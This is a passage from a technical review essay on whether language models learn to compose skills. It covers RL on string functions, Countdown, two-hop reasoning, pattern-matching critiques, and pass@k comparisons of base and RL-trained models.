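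Without RL, this model solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised that to about 20%, and RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. On puzzles with four numbers, the model trained on the mixture solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. None of the models was trained with RL on Countdown.

This is the best evidence that what the model learned was not specific to the functions it was trained on, because the two tasks have little in common beyond using one step's result in the next. But the effect fades quickly, and the model still solves only 6% of four-number puzzles.

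Another model had the same RL on string compositions but no fine-tuning on elementary Countdown, and it failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a task's primitives before a general skill of composing can help. That is plausible, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to add and multiply before the experiment. Either the missing primitive was narrower than arithmetic, such as searching for an expression that equals the target number, or heavy training on strings had made it hard for the model to use its arithmetic.

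The same doubt applies to the main experiment. By the end of the first stage, the model had trained on 116,000 examples that each required finding and applying one function. It may have ignored the second function because of this training, rather than because it had never learned to handle nested calls, which are common in computer code. If so, RL on pairs partly restored an ability from pre-training. Testing the original model on nested calls, with the definitions in the prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations.

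Whichever is right, the second stage involved substantial training. It ran for about 600 steps, each with 16 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or roughly 150,000 attempts in all.

### Two ways of knowing a fact

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a kind of composition closer to everyday use. An assistant often has to combine what it remembers with what it has just read. For example, a user might share a news article that names a magazine's new chief editor and ask what the editor's business partner does for a living. The model may have to take the editor's name from the article and recall who the partner is and what they do.

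Cheng and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people so that no model would have seen the facts before. The people were linked by 39 relations, such as "spouse", "advisor" and "business partner". Some relations appeared only in biographies that the model memorised during training, and the others only in biographies in the prompt. This let the researchers separately train *parametric reasoning*, which uses facts stored in the model's weights, and *contextual reasoning*, which uses facts in the prompt. The target task required both. The main model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and the questions involved paths of two to five relations.

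They tested the target task at three distances from the training questions. The nearest questions used familiar paths with new people. The next used new paths made of familiar relations, so that a model trained on "business partner, then job" and "business partner, then spouse" might face "spouse, then job". The farthest used paths with at least one relation that had never appeared in any training question. Accuracy after SFT alone was:

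| SFT on | Familiar paths | New paths, familiar relations | Paths with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the fall from 90% to 18% and conclude that SFT on the combined task leads to memorising rather than real integration of the skills. The middle column does not fit that conclusion well, because a model that had only memorised paths would not get 76% on new ones. SFT did teach the model to recombine relations it had practised, but not to include a relation that no question had used.

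Cheng and colleagues used RL to train several fine-tuned models on the same 12,800 combined questions. Only the model that already had both skills generalised well, nearly doubling its accuracy at all three distances. Models with only one of the skills did not, and neither did models fine-tuned on a small share of the combined task, even though these started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. The advantage remained when Cheng and colleagues matched the number of fine-tuning questions and the length of their paths. Mastery of the separate skills was therefore a better predictor of what RL could achieve than the starting score on the combined task.

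RL also changed where the model failed and why. Before RL, the model with both skills typically made its first mistake about a fifth of the way along the path, and 86% of these first mistakes were errors in using the prompt. After RL, it typically made its first mistake about 70% of the way along, and 70% of these were failures of memory. As with the string functions, the model had learned to follow the plan and now failed mainly at recalling individual parts.

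Further results support Hase's view. The model that had both skills improved significantly when trained on as few as 50 combined questions, whether by SFT or RL. When it was trained on 12,800, about 7% of the combined training set, its average accuracy matched that of a model fine-tuned on the whole set. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that combining the skills takes remarkably little training data.

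It might be low here because the two "atomic" skills already involve composition. The questions that train them also follow paths of two to five relations. Before the model saw a combined question, it had practised chaining facts from memory and chaining facts from the prompt, so it only had to learn to switch between the two. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend chaining to a new mixture of sources, but not that it can learn to chain from single steps.

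### Primitives that the experimenters did not teach

Yuan's and Cheng's groups both taught their models the primitives directly, so they knew what each model could do before it began to combine them. As a result, their experiments test composition and not what pre-training supplied. A model that has just finished thousands of drills on func_16 may differ from one that picked up a fact about geometry somewhere in several trillion words. The drills also guarantee that the model has the primitives, which researchers cannot assume in a real task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pre-training has already supplied the primitives of mathematics and programming, and that this is why RL in one of those areas often helps in others. Their experiments do not test this interpretation.

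The Countdown study by Park and colleagues comes closer to the natural case. They applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had already learned the four primitives, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in earlier training. Countdown also requires the solver to choose the operations and their order, which a nested call such as func_2(func_16(x)) specifies. To make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2, for example, the solver must find 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 unaided.

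Park and colleagues distinguish two abilities that most studies treat as one. *Length generalisation* is success on problems larger than those in training. *Compositional generalisation*, as they define it, is success on problems of familiar size that require a new arrangement of known operations. A model could in principle have the first without the second by repeating the same routine more times.

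To test generalization to longer puzzles, they trained the models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models' pass@32 was then 68% to 75% on puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% on puzzles with six. The 1.5-billion-parameter model soon produced most of the five-number patterns at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

To test new arrangements, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with its four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. After RL on the rest, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still produced the missing patterns, first with three numbers and later with four. Before RL, the model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that required them, even with a sampling budget 512 times that of training. By that account, RL taught the model when to use a pattern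 it could already write, which is a large part of composing in a puzzle like this.

The study also offers a reason why some compositions stay hard. To write A/(B − C/D), a model that produces text from left to right must write the division sign before it has worked out the divisor. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. After RL, the smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another. The largest model scored 80% and 91%. In a controlled comparison, SFT did not show the same order of difficulty, so the bottleneck seems to come from learning by trial and error and not from the puzzle alone.

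*Composition-RL* provides evidence from a less artificial task. It joined ordinary mathematics questions so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Besides its result for the 4-billion-parameter model described earlier, the paper reports that practice on two-question chains raised accuracy on three-question chains from 46% to 74% for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 70% to 80% for a 14-billion one, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion one. But these models could already solve many three-question chains without this practice. The paper also allows for a second explanation. Because a model needs the intermediate answer to get the final one, rewarding the final answer indirectly rewards correct intermediate work. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better answers to single questions.

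The experimenters could not inspect or vary the pre-training of any of these models. Abdulsalam and colleagues could, because they pre-trained their own model on the symbol-rewriting task. During RL it first became more reliable at the primitive steps and then began to merge them, collapsing several consecutive steps into one or carrying out independent steps together. It eventually solved problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When they varied the pre-training, they found that these strategies emerged only if pre-training had organised the primitive steps into procedures that RL could later compress. In their experiment, RL built the higher-level strategies from a weak way of using the steps together that the model had already learned in pre-training, so pre-training contributed more than the string experiments suggest.

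## The view that models reuse familiar patterns instead of combining skills

A language model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country often appear in the same texts and the United States is a common answer to such questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, and to avoid such shortcuts they exclude every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

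Sceptics suspect that much of what looks like combining skills is the reuse of familiar patterns, because pre-training text is large enough to contain pieces of most tasks already joined together. If so, how familiar a model is with a combination of skills should predict its success better than how well it has mastered each skill, as was the case for Lake and Baroni's networks on SCAN.

### Multiplication as a graph

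*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view. It represents each problem as a *computation graph*, in which every node is a value and arrows run from the inputs of a calculation to its result. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the carry gives 34, and joining the pieces gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, which corresponds roughly to composition depth. The graph's width is roughly the number of values the solver must track at once. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

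GPT-4, the strongest model Dziri and colleagues tested, multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero on longer numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Spelling out every intermediate step in the training examples did not fix this, and neither did training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. The researchers found the same pattern with logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

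To test whether the models were matching patterns, the researchers counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared in the training data. They had appeared significantly more often for the problems that the model got right. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size the model had not trained on, 82% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the model must have reached those answers in some way other than the one it wrote down.

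The counts show only a correlation. A model that really multiplies, but makes fewer mistakes in calculations it has practised, would produce the same correlation. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, so they could not check whether the models were multiplying or reusing familiar patterns.

They also argued that long chains are bound to fail because errors compound. A model that slips on 1% of steps and never recovers has only a 37% chance of getting through 100. If it makes a mistake at each step with probability ε and gets back on track with probability at most c per step, its chance s_n of being right after n steps satisfies

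s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) s_{n−1} + c

and this upper limit settles at c/(c + ε) for long chains. Dziri and colleagues took c to be tiny, because a calculation that starts from a wrong value will reach the right result only by luck. But c is not tiny for a model that checks its work and repairs its mistakes. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, the limit is 90%, however long the chain. The argument therefore depends on a habit that training can change.

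### What counts as familiar

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching in a way that allows predictions in advance. Without such predictions, a sceptic can explain any result afterwards by attributing success to similarity to the training data and failure to a lack of it.

Suppose that a task takes three symbols and that the answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). The learner sees only inputs and answers. It notices that the pairs (a, b) and (d, e) give the same answer when p follows them, and again when q follows them, so it can treat the two pairs as interchangeable. If it has also seen the answer to (a, b, r), it can now answer (d, e, r), which it has never seen. The *coverage* of a training set is every input that a learner can reach from the training examples by swaps like this. The number of shared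 contexts, k, measures how much evidence supports a swap. Beyond the coverage, swapping gives the learner no grounds for preferring any answer. (Chen and colleagues use "coverage" differently, for how much probability a pre-trained model gives to good answers.)

Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks of this form. They filled in f₁ and f₂ at random, so there was no other regularity to learn. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 50 symbols, however long training went on. Inside it, the models learned an input sooner when more shared contexts supported the swap. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar parts was connected to something in the data by at least one shared context. One was too few in practice, and the models needed about 20,000 examples to become fully accurate.

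Chang and colleagues proved that the amount of data this kind of learning needs for a two-step task with n symbols grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k). They measured exponents of 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 and 6.0, respectively. Making the model twenty times larger did not change the exponents. If language models generalised only by swapping fragments, larger models would not compose much better than small ones trained on the same data.

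But most real skills have more structure than random tables. Chang and colleagues point out that a learner can also use general properties of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or reuse one operation at several places in a chain. Their two-step task rules out both strategies, but Yuan's string functions do not. In Yuan's experiments, RL on pairs of functions also helped with longer chains of functions that the model had never combined in that training. It is hard to see how the model could have done this by swapping fragments.

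*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar dependence on hidden overlap between training and test. Models that answered directly scored 70–100% in some settings and close to zero in others, even when they had to combine only two functions. Much of the difference came from whether the test compositions were equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, if one function leaves its input unchanged, putting it before or after another function gives the same result, so a model can get a "new" composition right because it has seen an equivalent one. Models that wrote out their steps were more robust, but their results still varied a lot.

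### What a composite task costs

If a model reuses the primitive skills it has already learned, it should need few examples to learn a task that combines them. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) measured how many training examples models need for such tasks. One of their tasks, PEN, gives the model a list of short strings, such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql". Some of the strings form a chain, in which each string starts with the last two characters of the previous string in the chain. Here the chain goes from "ab" to "ab4fq". The model has to follow the chain but write down only the string to the right of each chain member, which gives "xy wv7ql".

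Following this chain takes three primitives: stepping left, finding a match and stepping right. Thomm and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on PEN and on simpler tasks that exercise each primitive. The model learned all the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn PEN, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks combined. Leaving the simpler tasks out of training made little difference, which suggests the model was learning PEN afresh. A basic search program given the simpler tasks as ready-made operations learned PEN from a single example.

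Three other tasks, including multiplication, also took more training examples to learn than their parts combined. This is more direct evidence against the reuse of learned skills than the counts in *Faith and Fate*, since the researchers knew exactly what the model had been trained on. But the model had no pre-training on text, so the result is of little use for judging Hase's conjecture.

The format of the answers probably also explains part of why the model needed so much data. For each string in a PEN answer, the model has to step left, match and step right without writing anything in between. One of the simpler tasks is the same problem except that the model also writes down the strings in the chain, and it learned that version with less than a tenth of the data. It needed the extra data to learn to combine the primitives without writing down the intermediate steps.

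Thomm and colleagues also tested pre-trained models. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro solved none of the PEN problems, even when the prompt included examples with every step worked out. GPT-4 solved 19% when it had a tool for running code. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained with RL to reason at length before answering, could not infer the task from examples alone, but it solved 70% when the prompt described the procedure.

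### Two facts in one question

Two-hop questions test silent composition in its simplest form. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They always put the two facts in separate training documents, then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. To answer, a model has to get from Russ to Hay, the *bridge* between the two facts, and from Hay to Showing.

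All four models, which ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, knew the individual facts. They answered the combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 other sets of people, with answers both with and without reasoning, so a lack of practice does not explain the failure. Training the models to store the first fact in earlier layers did not help, and neither did rewarding them for representing the bridge internally. Practice on some combinations therefore did not produce a general skill at combining facts without written steps, although Yuan and colleagues found such a skill when models wrote the steps out.

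The result depended heavily on where the facts came from. Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer at once if the two facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also do so if only one of the facts was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

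Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small network from scratch on invented facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been part of a two-hop question in training, even if it had seen the first fact only alone. It failed if it had seen the second fact only alone.

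They traced this to how the network splits a two-hop question between its layers. The lower layers look up the bridge, and the upper layers use the internal representation of the bridge to look up the second fact. But when the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only pass the answer on, so the fact is missing from the upper layers, where a two-hop question needs it. Real facts about Scala have probably often served as a second step in pre-training text, while the facts about Hay had not.

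This partly supports the sceptics, since the network could use a fact in second place only if it had already used that fact there. But the obstacle applies only to networks that run the input through each layer once. When Zhang and colleagues ran the input through the same layers twice, the network got much better at using facts it had seen only on their own.

Newer models are much better at answering such questions immediately. In early 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a set of questions from facts that models had already learned. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's age at death together with radon. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Anthropic's older Claude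 Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably track data through five or six hops without writing anything down.

It is unclear how much of this comes from pre-training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers pre-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then tested them on about the simplest two-hop question they could devise. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, named someone else born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Frontier models have had much more pre-training than these models, but also much more post-training, so their scores do not show which made the difference.

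### Mathematical skills trained separately

*OMEGA* tests for the same failure in mathematics, where models can write out their reasoning. The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem separately, with about a thousand training problems, and then tested it on problems that required both skills. Training worked well on most individual skills. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were around 6 points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

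They suspect that RL overfits to patterns within each skill. But some of the combined problems need more than the two skills. One pairing trains the model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial, then tests it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In the published example the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would still not have the answer. It would need the new idea that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials. The model also had not mastered every skill. RL raised its accuracy on one of them only from 6% to 22%.

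Even where the model had learned the individual skills well, the result fits the view that composing has to be learned as well as it fits the sceptics' view, because the model never practised a combined problem. Yuan's models also stayed poor at chains of functions after RL on single functions. Training the model on some pairs of skills together and testing it on other pairs would have helped separate the two views.

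*OMEGA* also tests stronger models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell to near zero on the most complex problems. The researchers examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about finding the rank of a matrix, which is a routine procedure. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the model's reasoning to under 40%, and guesses took its place. The calculations it did make became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 could carry out the steps but increasingly guessed instead, which is a failure of composition even though the procedure was familiar.

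### What written reasoning changes

Several of these failures shrink or disappear when the model writes out its steps. Once a model has written "Hay", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, so it no longer matters which layers store Hay's birthplace. In Chang's experiments, training the models to write the intermediate values cut the exponent for three-step tasks from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as much data instead of 6.0 times. The exponents for two, three and five steps became nearly the same. Much of the evidence for the sceptical view therefore concerns composition within a single pass through the network, and people who want a model to solve hard problems can usually let it write out its steps.

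GPT-3 still failed on larger multiplications after training on written steps. Chang and colleagues also found that a task stays difficult when one symbol affects the answer in two ways, as when x₂ helps determine the intermediate value and also enters the second step directly. Two pairs that give the same intermediate value are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂, so the model sees little evidence that the pairs produce the same value. Without written steps, the models did not master this task in ordinary training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar parts. With written steps they improved, but they still fell short of perfect accuracy under conditions that were enough for the simpler two-step task. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is partly why language models struggle with planning, where an early choice often matters again later, but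 they did not test this on planning problems.

The sceptics' prediction about unfamiliar combinations has been least accurate on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation designed many of the puzzles so that several rules apply at once or affect one another, and it does not publish the test puzzles. The best score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in July 2026. Models that could only repeat combinations they had seen would not have made that progress.

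A sceptic can answer that developers may have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so that even the hidden ones looked familiar. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because developers publish little about their training data. But this answer makes the sceptical view much weaker, because if enough training can make a hidden puzzle with interacting rules "familiar", then relying on familiar patterns no longer greatly limits what models can solve.

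The scores also do not show that light supervision is enough. The systems that achieved them went through heavy post-training, including a great deal of RL that rewarded long written reasoning, and a model could have learned to combine rules during such training. A rise from 3% to over 90% is what we would expect if combining rules took extended practice. The rise would support Hase's conjecture only if the pre-trained versions of these systems could do nearly as well after seeing a small number of easier puzzles with their solutions.

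## Whether the pre-trained model holds whole solutions or only their parts

If a pre-trained model sometimes produces complete correct solutions, RL may only be making them more frequent. If it never does, RL must have helped the model put them together from parts. Researchers sample the same model many times before and after RL to tell these cases apart.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues made this comparison on a wide range of models. For mathematics they took Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models straight from pre-training and paired each with a version that had gone through RL, with no SFT in between. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers usually drew 128 or 1,024 solutions to each problem. If c of n solutions are correct, the estimate of pass@k is the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a correct one:

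pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With one attempt, the RL-trained models were well ahead. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Programming results were similar, although the starting model had already received some post-training. In one block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

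Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a longer course of RL on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500:

| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
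| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training, when pass@256 had barely changed, and pass@256 fell clearly only with further training. In a separate comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three scored slightly higher on the Omni-MATH test. The evidence that RL adds few new solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always removes old ones.

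To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had a sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but lucky guesses were not the main reason for the base model's successes. Guessing is even less likely to work in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

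They then measured the perplexity of the RL-trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. The solutions had about the same perplexity as those the base model was most likely to write. But this test covered only two problems, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can be low even when a solution depends on a choice that the base model almost never makes. For example, if a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive step that the base model would choose once in 10,000 tries, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

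Their comparison with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, is better evidence. After distillation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tried. So pass@k at large k can detect new abilities when training adds them, and the RL in these experiments added few.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of attempts. RL raises the rate to 90% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves one problem on average and the RL-trained model solves 72. With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the base model solves about 92 and the RL-trained model solves 80. The two models solve the same number at about 160 attempts. The RL-trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first try, even though it can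 no longer solve 20 of the problems.

Any claim that a base model "cannot" solve a problem depends on the number of attempts, because a model that can solve it may still fail every time. A model with a success rate of one in 1,000 will fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time, and one with a success rate of one in 10,000 will do so about 90% of the time. The model described earlier, which picks the right next primitive a tenth of the time, solves four-step problems at a rate of one in 10,000.

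A success can also mislead. When the same model solves a four-step problem, it composes the solution by making four right choices in a row rather than retrieving a stored one. A correct sample proves that the base model can produce the whole solution, but doesn't show whether it recalled the solution or assembled it on the spot. So the results of Yue and colleagues count against the idea that RL supplied solutions the base model could not reach, but they are compatible with the base model composing solutions itself, which Hase's conjecture would lead us to expect.

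RL also samples a limited number of attempts. The 450-step run used 128 problems per step with eight attempts at each, or about 460,000 attempts in total and 230 for each training problem. RL can't reward a solution that never appears in those attempts, so it is not surprising that, on the training problems, 256 samples from the base model find nearly everything the RL-trained model finds. On a new problem, RL could still lead to solutions that the base model's samples miss, if what the model learns from one problem helps it with another.

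### Coverage and average loss

Theory can say more about which pre-trained models will benefit from repeated sampling. Pre-training reduces a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but a lower loss does not reliably lead to better results after RL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that *coverage* matters more, meaning how much probability the model gives to good responses. They define the coverage profile as

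Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where π is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the model, and the prompt x and response y come from the data. Cov_N is the share of responses that the model produces at least N times more rarely than the data do. It counts gaps, so a lower value is better.

The part of the loss that further training could remove is the average of log(π/π̂). Two models can have the same average but very different coverage. Suppose the average is 5 for both, and all the responses in the data are correct. Model A produces every response about 148 (e^5) times too rarely. Model B matches the data on half of the prompts, but produces the correct responses about 22,000 (e^10) times too rarely on the other half. With one attempt, A succeeds 0.7% of the time and B 50%. With 256 attempts, A succeeds 82% of the time and B only 51%. Cov_256 is zero for A and 50% for B, so we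 can use coverage to pick the better model for this budget, but not the loss, which is the same for both.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, in which the model produces N responses and a checker keeps the best. They also prove that learning to predict text improves coverage faster than it improves the loss. For example, if a very rare response never appears in the training sample, the model may give it a probability of zero. This makes the expected loss infinite but barely reduces coverage, because only a tiny share of prompts call for that response. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss grew in proportion to the length of the solutions, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. The loss also sometimes kept improving while coverage got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted pass@N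 better than the loss did.

Researchers usually cannot measure coverage directly because they don't know the true distribution of the data. The theory also assumes that the data already include good responses to the task with reasonable probability. It can therefore explain how a model keeps rare solutions from its training text, but not how a model could solve problems absent from that text, such as the string compositions that Yuan and colleagues withheld.

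Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that in their setting, RL on a base model with poor coverage needs a lot of computation but not necessarily a lot of feedback. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the ideal trained model to its probability under the base model. It is roughly the number of responses a learner must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. They prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling the model needs at least about this many samples, unless a strong penalty for drifting from the base model keeps the ideal model close to it. But if the algorithm deliberately seeks out informative responses, the number that someone has to mark can be much smaller.

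The proofs apply to simplified models, in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step replaces the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens. On a four-step problem, a learner that picks the right step a tenth of the time would need about forty tries if it could check each step as it went, instead of 10,000. Whether training can find a base model's rare solutions therefore depends partly on how it searches for them.

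### Planning and execution

A base model can miss a solution because it does not know which steps to take or because it makes mistakes in taking them. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, divide problem solving into planning, which means choosing the sequence of steps, execution, which means carrying them out, and verification, which means catching errors. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters by RL on school and competition mathematics, and drew 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem at several temperatures. (A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random.)

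Before RL, a high temperature hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance on easy problems and helped slightly on hard ones. After RL, temperature made little difference. The largest gains were about 45 points on training problems that the model had already solved in 40% of attempts, and about 35 points on test problems that it had solved in around 60%. Of the training problems that Qin and colleagues examined, RL enabled the model to solve only two that it had failed before, and it enabled no new solutions on the test problems. They call this limit the *coverage wall* and attribute it to weak planning.

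Qin and colleagues' own measurements only partly support that explanation. They had GPT-4.1-mini list the key steps of each reference solution and check whether the model's attempts included all of them. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Execution improved much more with model size, and they conclude that it was the main bottleneck on MATH-500. RL also helped execution more than planning. It reduced elementary errors and basic logical mistakes, but hardly changed the number of errors in high-school mathematics. Some of the unsolved problems may therefore need a fact or primitive that the model does not have. Planning could still be the obstacle on the hardest problems, since an average over the whole test would hide a few bad cases. Grading the plans for the unsolved problems alone would show whether it is. Qin and colleagues did not measure verification.

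Qin and colleagues built a toy task to test whether RL could get past this limit. The model had to infer a series of actions from an indirect description and apply them to a starting state, using transitions it had learned in pre-training. At first, as in mathematics, RL mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But pass@128 rose more when they removed misleading cues from the pre-training data, allowed fewer possible actions or gave the model four times as much RL data. They add that random search is more effective in a task this small than it would be in real mathematics. Even so, the limit moved when the data changed, so it is not a fixed property of RL.

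### Longer training and stricter marking

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It took roughly 16,000 GPU hours for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The researchers penalised the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one, to keep its answers from narrowing to a few kinds too early.

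These gains show that long training can keep improving performance, but pass@1 can rise a great deal without any new solution becoming available, as Yue and colleagues found. The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the result does not separate what RL added from what pre-training supplied.

Partial credit may be one way for RL to reach solutions that the starting model never samples, because it lets a model build up a solution in stages. In mathematics, the reward was all or nothing, and the researchers discarded problems on which every attempt failed. In programming, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed, so a program that handled some cases received some reward before any program handled them all.

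*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more abrupt progress. On families of synthetic programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls, models earned very little reward for a long time, then quickly learned to pass all the tests. This happened with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The paper takes the pattern as support for the view that RL can discover new procedures. That may be right, but a sudden rise could also occur if a very rare solution finally turned up and training then made it more common, since selection can begin with very little reward.

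Another reply is that Yue and colleagues gave credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, an RL-trained Qwen2.5-32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every K up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had compared the same two models by their final answers on the AIME and found that the base model overtook the RL-trained one as K increased. They also read some solutions by hand, but this does not settle the disagreement, because they covered only a few hard problems and checked only whether any of the solutions was sound. If the base model reasons soundly much less often than it answers correctly, RL did more than the curves based on final answers suggest, although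 it may still have been selecting sound solutions that the base model rarely produced.

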